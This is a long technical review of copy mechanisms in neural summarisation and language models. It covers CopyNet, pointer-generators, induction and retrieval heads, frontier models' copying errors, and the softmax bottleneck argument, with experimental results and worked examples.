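Gu and colleagues trained CopyNet on 2.4 million short news items from the Chinese social network Weibo and tested it on 725 more. CopyNet scored 35.0 on ROUGE-1 when it wrote in whole words, compared with 26.8 for an encoder-decoder with attention. When both models wrote in single Chinese characters, CopyNet scored 34.4 and the encoder-decoder scored 29.9.

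The gain was 8.2 points with words and 4.5 with characters. A model that writes characters can spell many names that a word list lacks, so plausibly a good part of the larger gain came from unknown words and some benefit remained without them. The comparison is rough because Gu and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier paper and did not train those models themselves.

The CopyNet dialogue experiment is a better test. It used 173 conversational patterns, such as replying to "hi, my name is" with a greeting that repeats the name, and filled the gaps with names, dates and similar items. CopyNet and the baseline both generated text one character at a time. When the test fillers came from the same pool as the training data, CopyNet's top reply was exactly right 61.2 per cent of the time and the baseline's 44.1 per cent. When none of the test fillers had appeared in training, CopyNet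 fell to 50.5 per cent and the baseline to 13.5 per cent.

The baseline in this test failed mainly at reproducing strings it had never seen before, as the original argument predicts. A limited vocabulary did not cause this, because the baseline could spell words out. But it was a small recurrent network trained on 6,500 examples, and a larger model with more training might have learned to reproduce such strings without a pointer.

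### Scores are not accuracy

None of these experiments measured how often the output agreed with the facts in the source. If a summary has "the 2015 rio olympic games" where the reference has "the 2016 rio olympic games", ROUGE still counts four of the five words as matches. It also penalises good paraphrases. In one of See and colleagues' examples, a children's jigsaw had stumped two politicians. The model without a pointer wrote "mystified" where the human summary had "flummoxed", and the word got no credit, just as a wrong year would get none.

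A pointer can raise a summary's ROUGE score without preventing any false statement. Replacing a placeholder with the right name adds a matching word, but "UNK won the election" was incomplete, not false. Staying close to the article's phrasing also raises the score. Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) found in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks* that the pointer-generator mostly copies whole phrases and sentences, a strategy that See and colleagues acknowledged ROUGE rewards. See and colleagues had no human ratings of their own summaries, but their presentation cited a rival system for which ROUGE and human judgement disagreed. That system scored 41.2 when trained purely to maximise ROUGE and 39.9 with a mixed objective, but people preferred the summaries from the mixed version. Shi and colleagues likewise report that the higher-scoring version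 was less readable.

See and colleagues based their claim about accuracy on reading the output. They wrote that the pointer-generator copied factual details correctly almost every time and that there were "no fabrications", but they didn't publish a count of errors. In their main example, the pointer-generator without coverage wrote that Buhari plans to "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria", but in the article he promised to fight corruption nationwide and to curb violence in the northeast. The model joined two correct fragments into a claim he had not made. The version with coverage avoided this error.

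CopyNet made a more serious mistake of the same kind. One Weibo item said it was still too early for magnesium batteries to go into mass production and replace lithium ones. CopyNet copied the words about mass production and replacing lithium batteries but left out "too early", so its summary said the replacement was going to happen. Every word in that claim came from the source, so the argument for copying, which concerns the choice of individual words, doesn't cover this error.

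### Weak baselines and other remedies

The networks without a pointer were unusually prone to the errors that copying was meant to fix. See and colleagues' summariser learned its word vectors only from the summarisation data. *Learning to Compute Word Embeddings On the Fly* (2018) notes that this usually produces poor vectors for rare words, so researchers often train the vectors on other text first.

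In their headline-generation experiment, Gulcehre and colleagues started from pretrained vectors and used a vocabulary of 75,000 words for the headlines. Their pointer raised ROUGE-1 only from 34.87 to 35.19, a difference small enough that it could be chance with 2,000 test examples. Copies were also so rare in the training data that the pointer had little to learn from.

They had hoped for a larger gain from the version in which the pointer handled names and other entities, since it had far more copies to learn from, but the gain was even smaller, from 34.89 to 35.11. This version replaced each entity with a number, and the same few numbers recurred in every document, so no name was rare any more. They suspected that this was why the pointer helped so little, which agrees with the rare-word argument. In English-to-French translation, where many words were missing from the 30,000-word vocabulary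 used for each language, the pointer brought a much larger gain, raising the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 20.19 to 23.76.

A model can also make fewer rare-word errors without copying. According to *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* (2017), the output layer favours common words too much. A word's logit depends on the length of its vector as well as the direction, so a common word with a long vector can score higher than a rare word that fits better. Fixing the lengths of the word vectors and the hidden state to a constant helped, and together with one other remedy it raised BLEU scores by up to 4.3 points across eight language pairs. Rare-word errors alone therefore do not show that a model needs a pointer, since some of them come from how the output layer scores words.

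### What word pieces and pretraining have changed

Word pieces solved the problem of unknown words. They also help with rare words, because a piece occurs in many different words, so its vector gets more training than the vector for any one rare name. Pretraining on large amounts of text helps further, since a word that is rare in CNN/Daily Mail may occur thousands of times in the pretraining text. Shi and colleagues report that a pretrained encoder-decoder outscored earlier summarisers, including the pointer-generator, on several datasets after training on only a limited number of summaries.

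A model can still get a name wrong if it has never seen it before, because it has to produce all the word pieces in the right order. If it gets each of four pieces right 98 per cent of the time, it gets the whole name right only 92 per cent of the time. A pointer helps less with this than it did in 2017, when See and colleagues' model could copy a whole word in one step. A pointer over word pieces also has to choose each piece correctly.

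Word pieces don't prevent a model from confusing common words, such as 2015 and 2016, because these errors don't depend on the size of the vocabulary or on the vectors of rare words. Better training may make the errors less frequent, but a model without a pointer still has to pick the right year from a vocabulary that contains all the others. The experiments of 2016 and 2017 cannot show whether a pointer would still help a modern model avoid these errors, because none of their baselines was a transformer.

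## The case that transformers already copy and need no pointer

Every attention layer in a transformer can fetch information from earlier tokens, so a separate copy mechanism looked redundant. Chang and colleagues give this as a major reason why leading pretrained models rarely include one.

Early results on CNN/Daily Mail supported this view. In *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer*, Khandelwal, Clark and colleagues (2019) pretrained a decoder-only transformer on Wikipedia, then trained it to summarise without a copy mechanism. It scored 39.65 on ROUGE-1, about the same as See and colleagues' pointer-generator with coverage (39.53) and a smaller transformer with copying and coverage (39.25). These models differ in size and training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the pointer. With only 1 per cent of the training summaries, the pretrained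 model scored 13.1 on ROUGE-2 and the smaller transformer with copying scored 2.5, so pretraining helped far more than a pointer did.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested a pretrained encoder-decoder whose attention from summary to article started from random values. With the same 1 per cent of the data, it scored 2.3. Its summary of an article about a man who sells Boston snow by post mentioned "30,000 bottles of snow", which the article did not. The decoder-only model correctly reported that he ships six pounds in an insulated Styrofoam box. Both models could attend to the article, but only the decoder-only model had pretrained attention weights for doing so.

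### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how a transformer copies without a pointer. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Take the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursleys" recurs and the model splits it into "D", "urs" and "leys":

1. In an earlier layer, one head passes information from each token to the token after it. The vector at the first "leys" now records that "urs" came before it.
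2. When the text reaches "urs" again, the second head, called the induction head, compares its query with the keys of all earlier positions. The query matches the key that records a preceding "urs", so most of the attention goes to the earlier "leys".
3. The induction head adds a vector to the hidden state that raises the logit of "leys" in the output layer.

An induction head's copying rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Unlike a pointer, the head needs the output layer to turn its vector into a token.

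A one-layer model cannot do this, because the keys have to contain information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing each token's key with the key of the token before it. One-layer models then gained the ability.

In models with two or more layers, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Their loss had been less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, and this gap grew to about 0.4 nats. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of this benefit disappeared. They did not run this test on their largest models, for which their evidence was mostly correlational.

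*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse without them, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two kinds of induction head in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token heads copy one token at a time. Concept heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning, so they also help with translation. Without its token heads, a model could no longer repeat lists of random tokens, but it could still repeat lists of English words. When asked to repeat a sentence, Llama-2-7B without 32 of its token heads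 wrote a paraphrase, changing "in many cases" to "many times" and dropping "not without pleasure". The results were less clear for Pythia, one of the four models. A transformer can therefore copy the gist of a passage through its concept heads even when its token heads fail to copy the wording, and a near-equivalent may be an error if the passage contains a date or a surname.

### Retrieval heads

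Induction heads continue a pattern that has already begun, but answering a question from a document requires the model to find a passage by its relevance to the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that do this. They inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park into a long unrelated text and asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. A head scored a hit whenever the token it attended to most was in the inserted sentence and was the token the model was outputting. They called a head a retrieval head if it scored hits on at least 10 per cent of the inserted sentence's tokens on average.

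About 5 per cent of the heads in each model met this threshold. Disabling 50 heads with the highest scores brought every model's score on the test below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads did much less damage. With some of the retrieval heads disabled, a model might recall the sandwich but forget the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a fluent and plausible answer that the text doesn't support. (The "factuality" in the paper's title is faithfulness in the sense used here.)

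Wu and colleagues also wrote questions about recent news articles, so that the model could not answer from memory. Disabling retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2 per cent in one setting and 23.1 per cent in another. The intact model still made some errors when these heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the text, much as a pointer can select the wrong name.

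Wu and colleagues compare CopyNet to a single attention head that copies, but a transformer uses many. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B met their definition of retrieval at a typical step, but 238 did so at least once during the test. The set of active heads changed substantially from one token to the next. Disabling up to 20 of the heads active at each step reduced the model's accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, even though other heads partly took over.

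Long-document training seems to build on copying heads that a model already has. Wu and colleagues found nearly the same retrieval heads before and after such training. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged four retrieval heads after pretraining and seven after further training, and it kept the original four.

### How Qwen3-8B copies a name

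*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen3-8B copies names through its 36 layers. The study used 100 famous names in five short prompts, such as "Orwell is my friend" followed by a question asking for the friend's name.

In one experiment, He and colleagues let the model access the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the right person when the window was in the first half of the network, but it did when the window was in the second half. Results were best around layer 20 and near the end, with a dip around layer 24. They then blocked access to the name within a window of eight layers and left it open elsewhere. The same two groups of layers mattered most.

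In another experiment, He and colleagues stopped the words around the name from attending to it, while the position that produces the answer could still attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different version of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". On two of the prompts, it often failed to identify the person at all. For example, when asked which of "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" was a person's name, the model answered "Mouse".

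When He and colleagues blocked the answer position from attending to the name but left the other words intact, nearly all the answers were wrong, so the surrounding words generally did not store the name. In the two prompts with the most failures, the surrounding words influenced how strongly the later layers attended to the name. Restoring this attention corrected almost all the failures to identify the person. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two early layers also brought back many exact copies.

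A pointer could prevent errors like "George", which does not appear in the prompt. But a pointer computes its weights from the same hidden states, so damage to those states could also make it select "Mouse". Deliberate interference caused the errors, and the experiment covered only one model and familiar names. An unfamiliar name would be a harder test, because the model could not complete it from memory.

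### Frontier models make copying errors

Copying a single name is easy for a large model, but copying a long string exactly is hard. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus in June 2026. One task was to repeat a string of 128 to 4,095 characters, each one of two symbols. The other was to rewrite 200 to 500 comma-separated numbers as a Python list. The numbers imitated measurements of periodic signals, so the same short sequence recurred many times.

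All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, although all the inputs were well within the lengths the models can process. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50 per cent. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol or number was right, so a model that copied each token correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would reproduce a 1,000-token string perfectly in only 37 per cent of attempts. Wen and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini.

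Copying errors also depended on how regular the string was, not only on its length. In another test with GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped some of them at random. The models copied the strings with fewer flips less accurately, even though those strings were more regular.

Wen and colleagues conjecture that the models mix two methods of copying. In the first, the model uses position, so it writes the 40th symbol by finding the 40th symbol of the source. This method is always correct, but the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string. With three tokens separating source and copy, the distance is 103 for a string of 100 symbols and 503 for a string of 500. Most current models encode position in a way that makes a fixed distance easy to learn and a varying one hard.

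The second method uses context, as an induction head does. It finds where the last few symbols occurred in the source and copies what came next. This fails when the source repeats itself. In 01100111, the sequence 011 occurs twice, followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second. Ordinary prose can cause the same problem. Once the models that Olsson and colleagues studied had acquired induction heads, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley".

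Wen and colleagues support the conjecture with small transformers they trained to copy. Models trained on random strings of equally likely symbols copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings where one symbol was more common, which contain more repetition. Training on those uneven strings largely fixed the problem, but only up to the lengths seen in training. In a two-layer model, the final attention head attended to both the correct position and wrong positions nearby.

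A one-layer transformer with the usual kinds of position encoding provably cannot copy all strings of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. Two layers are enough for much longer strings, so large models have the capacity to copy by position, but training apparently leads them to a less reliable method.

Their remedy changes how the model encodes position and does not add a pointer. Each token gets a row and a column number, and each line break starts a new row. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, each symbol and its copy are the same number of columns apart. This table shows the percentage of strings that two models with 1.4 billion parameters copied exactly after training on uneven strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The nested strings, which neither model saw in training, are made by repeatedly doubling a string, with a random symbol between the two copies.

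| Length | Uneven strings, usual encoding | Uneven strings, rows and columns | Nested strings, usual encoding | Nested strings, rows and columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 26.8 | 100 | 8.7 | 98.1 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 92.0 | 0 | 92.6 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 61.8 | 0 | 87.3 |

These failures undermine the claim that attention already copies reliably, but they are weak evidence that a pointer would help. An output layer can easily choose between two symbols, so the hard part is finding the right position. A pointer also finds positions by matching queries with keys, so two identical passages could make it fail in the same way.

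### Fewer induction heads in models with a copy head

Godey and Artzi pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same data, some with a pointer (their Copy-Paste head) and some without. They tested the models on sequences of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The first half is unpredictable, but a model that copies can predict all of the repeat.

When the sequence was 2,048 tokens long, the ordinary model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 nats on the second half, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary. It therefore gave the correct token, as a geometric mean, about a twentieth of the probability that a uniform guess would have, even though the sequence was shorter than the 4,096 tokens it had trained on. The corresponding model with a copy head predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length, as did a copy-head model in which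 most layers could see only the last 256 tokens.

Godey and Artzi also counted induction heads, which they defined as heads that gave on average more than 0.3 of their attention to the token that induction would select. With sequences of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 and the models with a copy head had 4. They conclude that the copy head takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. The copy head probably cannot replace the whole circuit, because to select "leys" after "urs", the pointer's key at "leys" still has to record what came before it, and the backbone has to supply that information.

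Repeating random tokens is an extreme test because a model trained on web pages has rarely had to do it. When Godey and Artzi instead hid a seven-digit number in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of ordinary filler text, the copy head helped the full-attention model less, raising its average score from 49.7 to 54.8. In a model with a 256-token window in every layer, the copy head raised the score from 14.3 to 99.4, but there the pointer also gave access to text that the backbone could no longer access.

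### What it means that a transformer can copy

The removal experiments show that ordinary training produces circuits that copy, and that models depend on them. This refutes the strongest argument for pointers, that a model cannot copy without one. The experiments do not show that the circuits are reliable. Models with induction heads still lose track of their position in repetitive strings, and Godey and Artzi's ordinary models had more induction heads than the copy-head models but copied random sequences worse.

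The existence of a circuit also doesn't show that it is easy to learn. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the training time before an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. Large models can tolerate some delay, because they train on far more text than the few billion tokens after which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear. A pointer could still reduce training time or make copying more reliable, and either benefit could come from bypassing the output layer, which every induction head has to work through.

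## The case that the output layer cannot express the right probabilities

Chang and colleagues argue that the output layer limits a copying transformer because it cannot produce certain sets of probabilities, whatever the hidden state. On this view, a pointer helps mainly by giving the model a second way to score words, and much less by giving it access to the source.

### The rank limit

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) derives the limit by arranging a model's predictions in a table. Each row is a context, each column is a token, and each entry is the logarithm of the token's probability in that context. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows from which every row can be built by scaling and adding.

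The logits come first. With D numbers in the hidden state h, the logit of token v is

$$w_v \cdot h = h_1 w_{v1} + h_2 w_{v2} + \dots + h_D w_{vD}$$

A row of logits is therefore a weighted sum of D fixed rows. The first of these lists the first number in every token's vector, the next lists the second number, and so on. Only the weights, which are the entries of h, change with the context, so the table of logits has rank at most D. To get log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts one number, the logarithm of its denominator Z, from every logit in the row:

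$$\log p(v) = w_v \cdot h - \log Z$$

Subtracting the same number from every entry in a row is the same as adding a multiple of a row of ones. Doing this to each row raises the table's rank by at most 1, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most D + 1.

If the correct table has a higher rank than the output layer allows, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context. A better backbone or more data cannot help, since they only improve the choice of the hidden vector h. See and colleagues' summariser had a rank limit of 257 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

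Yang and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the correct table for English has a high rank. They acknowledged that nobody can check this directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. Their reasoning was that words depend strongly on context. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. They also doubted that a few hundred basic meanings could be combined to give all the others, which is roughly what a low rank would imply. A larger D raises the limit, but in the recurrent models of the time, increasing D beyond several hundred brought no benefit.

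### King or woman

The rank argument shows that some predictions may be out of reach, but not which ones. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) gives an example. A jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first, and the text breaks off after he "decided on the". The next word should be "king" or "woman", but GPT-2 may rank "queen" second.

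The cause is a regularity in word vectors. Contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, so training makes the difference between the vectors of the first pair similar to that of the second. The four vectors then form a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners. If the parallelogram is exact,

$$w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$$

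Multiplying both sides by any hidden state shows that the two pairs have the same total logit. Exponentials turn sums into products, so for every hidden state

$$P(\text{king})\,P(\text{woman}) = P(\text{queen})\,P(\text{man})$$

Suppose "king" and "woman" each have probability p. The probabilities of the other two words then multiply to p². Two positive numbers with that product add up to at least 2p, so the four words together take at least 4p, and p cannot exceed 1/4. There is also a limit when "king" and "woman" have different probabilities. The square roots of P(king) and P(woman) can add up to at most 1, so if "king" gets 0.64, "woman" gets at most 0.04.

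Here is an example with two-number vectors and only these four words in the vocabulary. The hidden state is (2, 2).

| Word | Vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.01 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 6 | 0.10 |
| king | (2, 1) | 6 | 0.10 |
| queen | (2, 2) | 8 | 0.78 |

The best hidden state for an even split between opposite corners is (0, 0), which gives each word a probability of 0.25. The restriction affects only opposite corners. A hidden state of (6, −6) gives "king" alone 0.995, and (6, 0) gives the neighbouring corners "king" and "queen" about 0.499 each.

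Chang and McCallum extended their result to the vectors in real models, which form parallelograms only approximately. In their example, the mismatch between the two sums has a length of at most 0.01 and the hidden state has a length of at most 20, so the total logits of the two pairs differ by at most 0.2. That raises the ceiling for an even split from 25 to about 26 per cent. A difference of 4 would raise it to 44 per cent, so the strength of the limit depends on how exact the parallelogram is. Increasing D does not remove the limit if the parallelogram remains.

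To test the theory, they collected sets of four words related by analogy and put two words from each set into sentence templates. One template describes visits to Paris and Germany and ends "I love one of the places more, which is". They trained GPT-2 Small on 122,000 such contexts and tested it on word pairs it had not seen. If the theory is right, the model should find it harder to predict words at opposite corners of the parallelogram than words at neighbouring corners, and a better output layer should help most with opposite corners. They compared the ordinary output layer with a mixture of three softmaxes, which can split the probability evenly between the two words. The table gives the perplexities.

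| Relation | Opposite corners, ordinary | Opposite corners, mixture | Neighbours, ordinary | Neighbours, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals and countries | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Capitals of the world | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| Cities and states | 2.25 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Family words | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

The place names mostly fit the prediction, especially the common capitals. The family words, which are closest to the king and woman example, do not, because the mixture helped only slightly, and about equally, with both kinds of pair. Chang and McCallum also froze the word vectors during this training, since GPT-2 would otherwise have memorised the training pairs. The test therefore shows what GPT-2 can do with its existing vectors, but a model pretrained on many such sentences might arrange its vectors differently.

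### How a pointer gets around the limit

A pointer scores words by the hidden states at their positions, which depend on the text, rather than by the output layer's fixed vectors. "King" and "woman" can therefore have similar hidden states in the jester's story and different ones in another. "Queen" and "man" don't appear in the jester's story, so the pointer gives them zero probability. If the pointer gives "king" and "woman" 0.5 each and has 90 per cent of the weight, the probabilities in the table above change to about 0.46 each for "king" and "woman" and 0.08 for "queen".

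*HISTALIGN* (Wan, Zhang and Bansal, 2023) makes the same point in terms of rank. It studies a cache, a close relative of the pointer that compares the current hidden state with earlier ones and raises the scores of the tokens that followed them. Adding these scores amounts to giving each word a new vector in every context, so the model no longer builds all its predictions from the same D fixed rows, and the limit of D no longer applies. Attention inside the backbone cannot remove the limit, because it only changes the hidden state. If the limit matters in practice, this answers the argument that a transformer's own copying makes a pointer redundant.

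A model that can express the right split may still not produce it. In the jester example, Wan and colleagues found that an existing cache model gave high cache probabilities to "to" and "jester", and "king" and "woman" were still not the most probable words.

The account also implies that a model could avoid the limit without pointing. In the four-word example, suppose the model keeps the same word vectors but scores "king" and "woman" with the hidden state (2, 2) and the other two words with (0, 0). The logits are then 6, 6, 0 and 0, and the two wanted words each get a probability of about 0.499. This requires only a record of which words have appeared in the context. Chang and colleagues call this a context partition and used it to test whether pointing itself matters.

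Neither method helps when the candidates are missing from the context. After "My favorite actor is Ryan", the next word could be "Reynolds" or "Gosling", but a pointer can't select either because neither appears in the context. A pointer also has trouble avoiding words that are already there. After a list of tennis, baseball, golf and basketball, the next word should be a sport that isn't on the list. The version with a pointer sentinel still ranked "tennis" first, with a probability of 0.095. Chang and colleagues' combined method, which can give words in the context very low scores, ranked "football" and "volleyball" highest.

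### Mixtures of softmaxes

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy that involves no copying. Their mixture of softmaxes turns the hidden state into K different vectors, h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>K</sub>, runs a full softmax with each, and averages the resulting probabilities with weights π<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1:

$$p(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h_k)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h_k)}$$

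In the four-word example, the vector (6, −6) gives nearly all the probability to "king" and (−6, 6) gives nearly all of it to "woman". Averaging the two sets of probabilities equally gives each of those two words about 0.498. The averaging must come after the probabilities are computed, because averaging the two vectors first gives (0, 0), which gives every word 0.25. The earlier proof about rank does not apply to the averaged probabilities, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not a weighted sum of D fixed rows.

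On the Penn Treebank, the mixture lowered the perplexity of a strong recurrent model from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters, raising the probability of the correct words by about 5 per cent on average. The gain was smaller in GPT-2 Small, where Chang and McCallum measured a fall in perplexity from 24.06 to 23.81 on Wikipedia, or about 1 per cent. Each softmax scores the whole vocabulary, so using three increased the time per batch from 84 to 130 milliseconds. In similar tests by Chang and colleagues, an ordinary output layer took 83 milliseconds, a mixture 130 and a pointer sentinel 94, so the pointer avoids the output layer's limit with much less added time.

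All the vectors in a mixture come from one hidden state, so they cannot move independently. Chang and McCallum extended the mixture to also draw on hidden states from earlier positions and layers, and to use different vectors for different parts of the vocabulary. This lowered the Wikipedia perplexity to 23.45. The improvement was three to five times larger in the most ambiguous 5 to 10 per cent of contexts than elsewhere. This fits their explanation, although ambiguous contexts also leave more room for any improvement.

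In *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) found that the rank of a model's table is not closely correlated with how well the model predicts text. Chang and McCallum accept that the rank theory does not fully explain why mixtures help, and offer their geometric account to replace it.

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) offers similar evidence. It represents each token by several short codes and predicts them one after another, which raises the upper bound on the rank. Among models with about a billion parameters, the one with an ordinary output layer had a bound of 2,048 and scored 30.4 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. With three codes, the bound was 6,144 and the score 35.8, and with four codes, they were 8,192 and 35.3. Xue and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to the higher rank, but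 the four-code model scored slightly lower than the three-code model despite its higher bound, and the codes also change how the model represents rare words.

### From wrong probabilities to false statements

The limit could cause a factual error when two words from the source are both acceptable and a third word lies between them. The third word takes some of their probability, and a model that samples its words will sometimes output it. After training on the templates, GPT-2 completed the sentence about Paris and Germany with "Paris" at 0.893, "France" at 0.045 and "Germany" at 0.033. Sampling would therefore produce "France", which the speaker had not mentioned, more often than "Germany".

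Chang and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve an analogy. In the prompt, someone has plates, keys, scissors, toys and balloons in front of them and picks up one. GPT-2 with its ordinary output layer gave "phone", which was not listed, a probability of 0.020 and "balloons" 0.019. With a pointer sentinel, the five most probable words were the five listed objects.

Cutting off improbable words before sampling does not fully solve the problem. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) points out that no threshold can remove a bad word while keeping a good one that ranks below it. For example, any threshold that excludes "France" at 0.045 also excludes "Germany" at 0.033. The paper's alternative uses the output layer's vectors to work out which words the bottleneck may have affected, whatever their rank.

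This limit matters much less for a model that always outputs the most probable word. With the exact parallelogram, the hidden state (0.4, −0.4) gives "king" 0.36, "woman" 0.16 and the other two words 0.24 each. Random sampling would produce a wrong word 48 per cent of the time, but the most probable word is still "king", which is correct. GPT-2 also ranked "Paris" first in the template. When the source allows only one answer, such as the winner of an election, the model doesn't have to split probability between words. The limit is therefore a plausible cause of some errors in sampled text, but a weaker explanation for wrong names and numbers in summaries.

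### Whether the limit matters in practice

The mathematical objections to this case concern how much a small hidden state can express. *Lost in Backpropagation* proves that a hidden state of two numbers is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. If the word vectors are arranged around a circle, a hidden state pointing at one of them gives that word the highest logit, and increasing the hidden state's magnitude raises the word's probability from an equal share towards 1. According to the same paper, *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the result from the single most likely token to more complex distributions over the top tokens.

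*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that an output layer can come as close as desired to splitting probability equally among any k words if and only if D, the size of the hidden state, is at least 2k. Two equally likely words therefore need a hidden state of only four numbers, and 4,096 numbers are enough for any 2,048 words.

One way to achieve this for two words is to number the words in the vocabulary and give word t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To select words a and b, the model sets its hidden state so that the logit of word t is

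$$-\beta\,(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$$

plus a constant, which the softmax ignores. This is zero for a and b and negative for every other word, and a larger β pushes the others' probabilities towards zero. If "king" is 1, "queen" 2, "woman" 3 and "man" 4, a β of 6 gives "king" and "woman" 0.499 each.

The problem with "king" and "woman" therefore comes from where their vectors lie, and a small D does not make it unavoidable. However, these proofs allow any arrangement of the word vectors, and the one just described would be useless for learning because it places words by number and ignores their meaning. The result also requires finely tuned hidden states. If they are imprecise, the same paper puts the required D on the order of k log(V/k) for a vocabulary of V words, using randomly drawn word vectors. Chang and McCallum can reply that trained models place similar words close together because this helps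 them generalise, and that parallelograms are a by-product.

Under a stricter form of the limit, some words could never be the model's first choice. A word at (1.5, 1.5), in the middle of the parallelogram, would have a logit equal to the average of the four corners' logits, so it could never rank first. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez looked for such words in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) and found that they are rare in practice. Even splits may also be uncommon in ordinary text. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) notes that next-token probabilities are often concentrated on very few candidates. Godey and Artzi, who favour a different explanation for the success of pointers, still accept that the bottleneck partly limits what models can express in practice.

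Chang and colleagues also tested for the problem in a much larger model, a version of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters and a hidden state of about 12,000 numbers. Given the jester prompt, it assigned a probability of around 67 per cent to "woman" and only a small probability to "queen". Given lists of objects or names, it strongly favoured one option, and the favoured option could change when they reordered the list. They concluded that increasing a model's size reduces the bottleneck but does not remove it.

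This is weak evidence for a bottleneck. The parallelogram would typically give some probability to "queen" or "man", but GPT-3.5 largely avoided "queen". A lopsided choice between two permissible words is not clearly a mistake, since nobody knows how often real writers would have the jester choose the woman. The output layer's vectors stay the same when the list is reordered, so the effect of word order must come from the hidden state rather than the output layer. A proper test would use many prompts with known proportions and compare different output layers on the same backbone.

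*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the conjecture about language directly. It counted which tokens followed each of roughly 84,000 strings in the training data of the Pythia models, then fitted an output layer with D = 2,560 to these counts, choosing the hidden state for each string freely. The fitted layer matched the counts far more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. At least for these strings, an output layer of ordinary size could express nearly the right probabilities, but the trained models did not learn to produce them.

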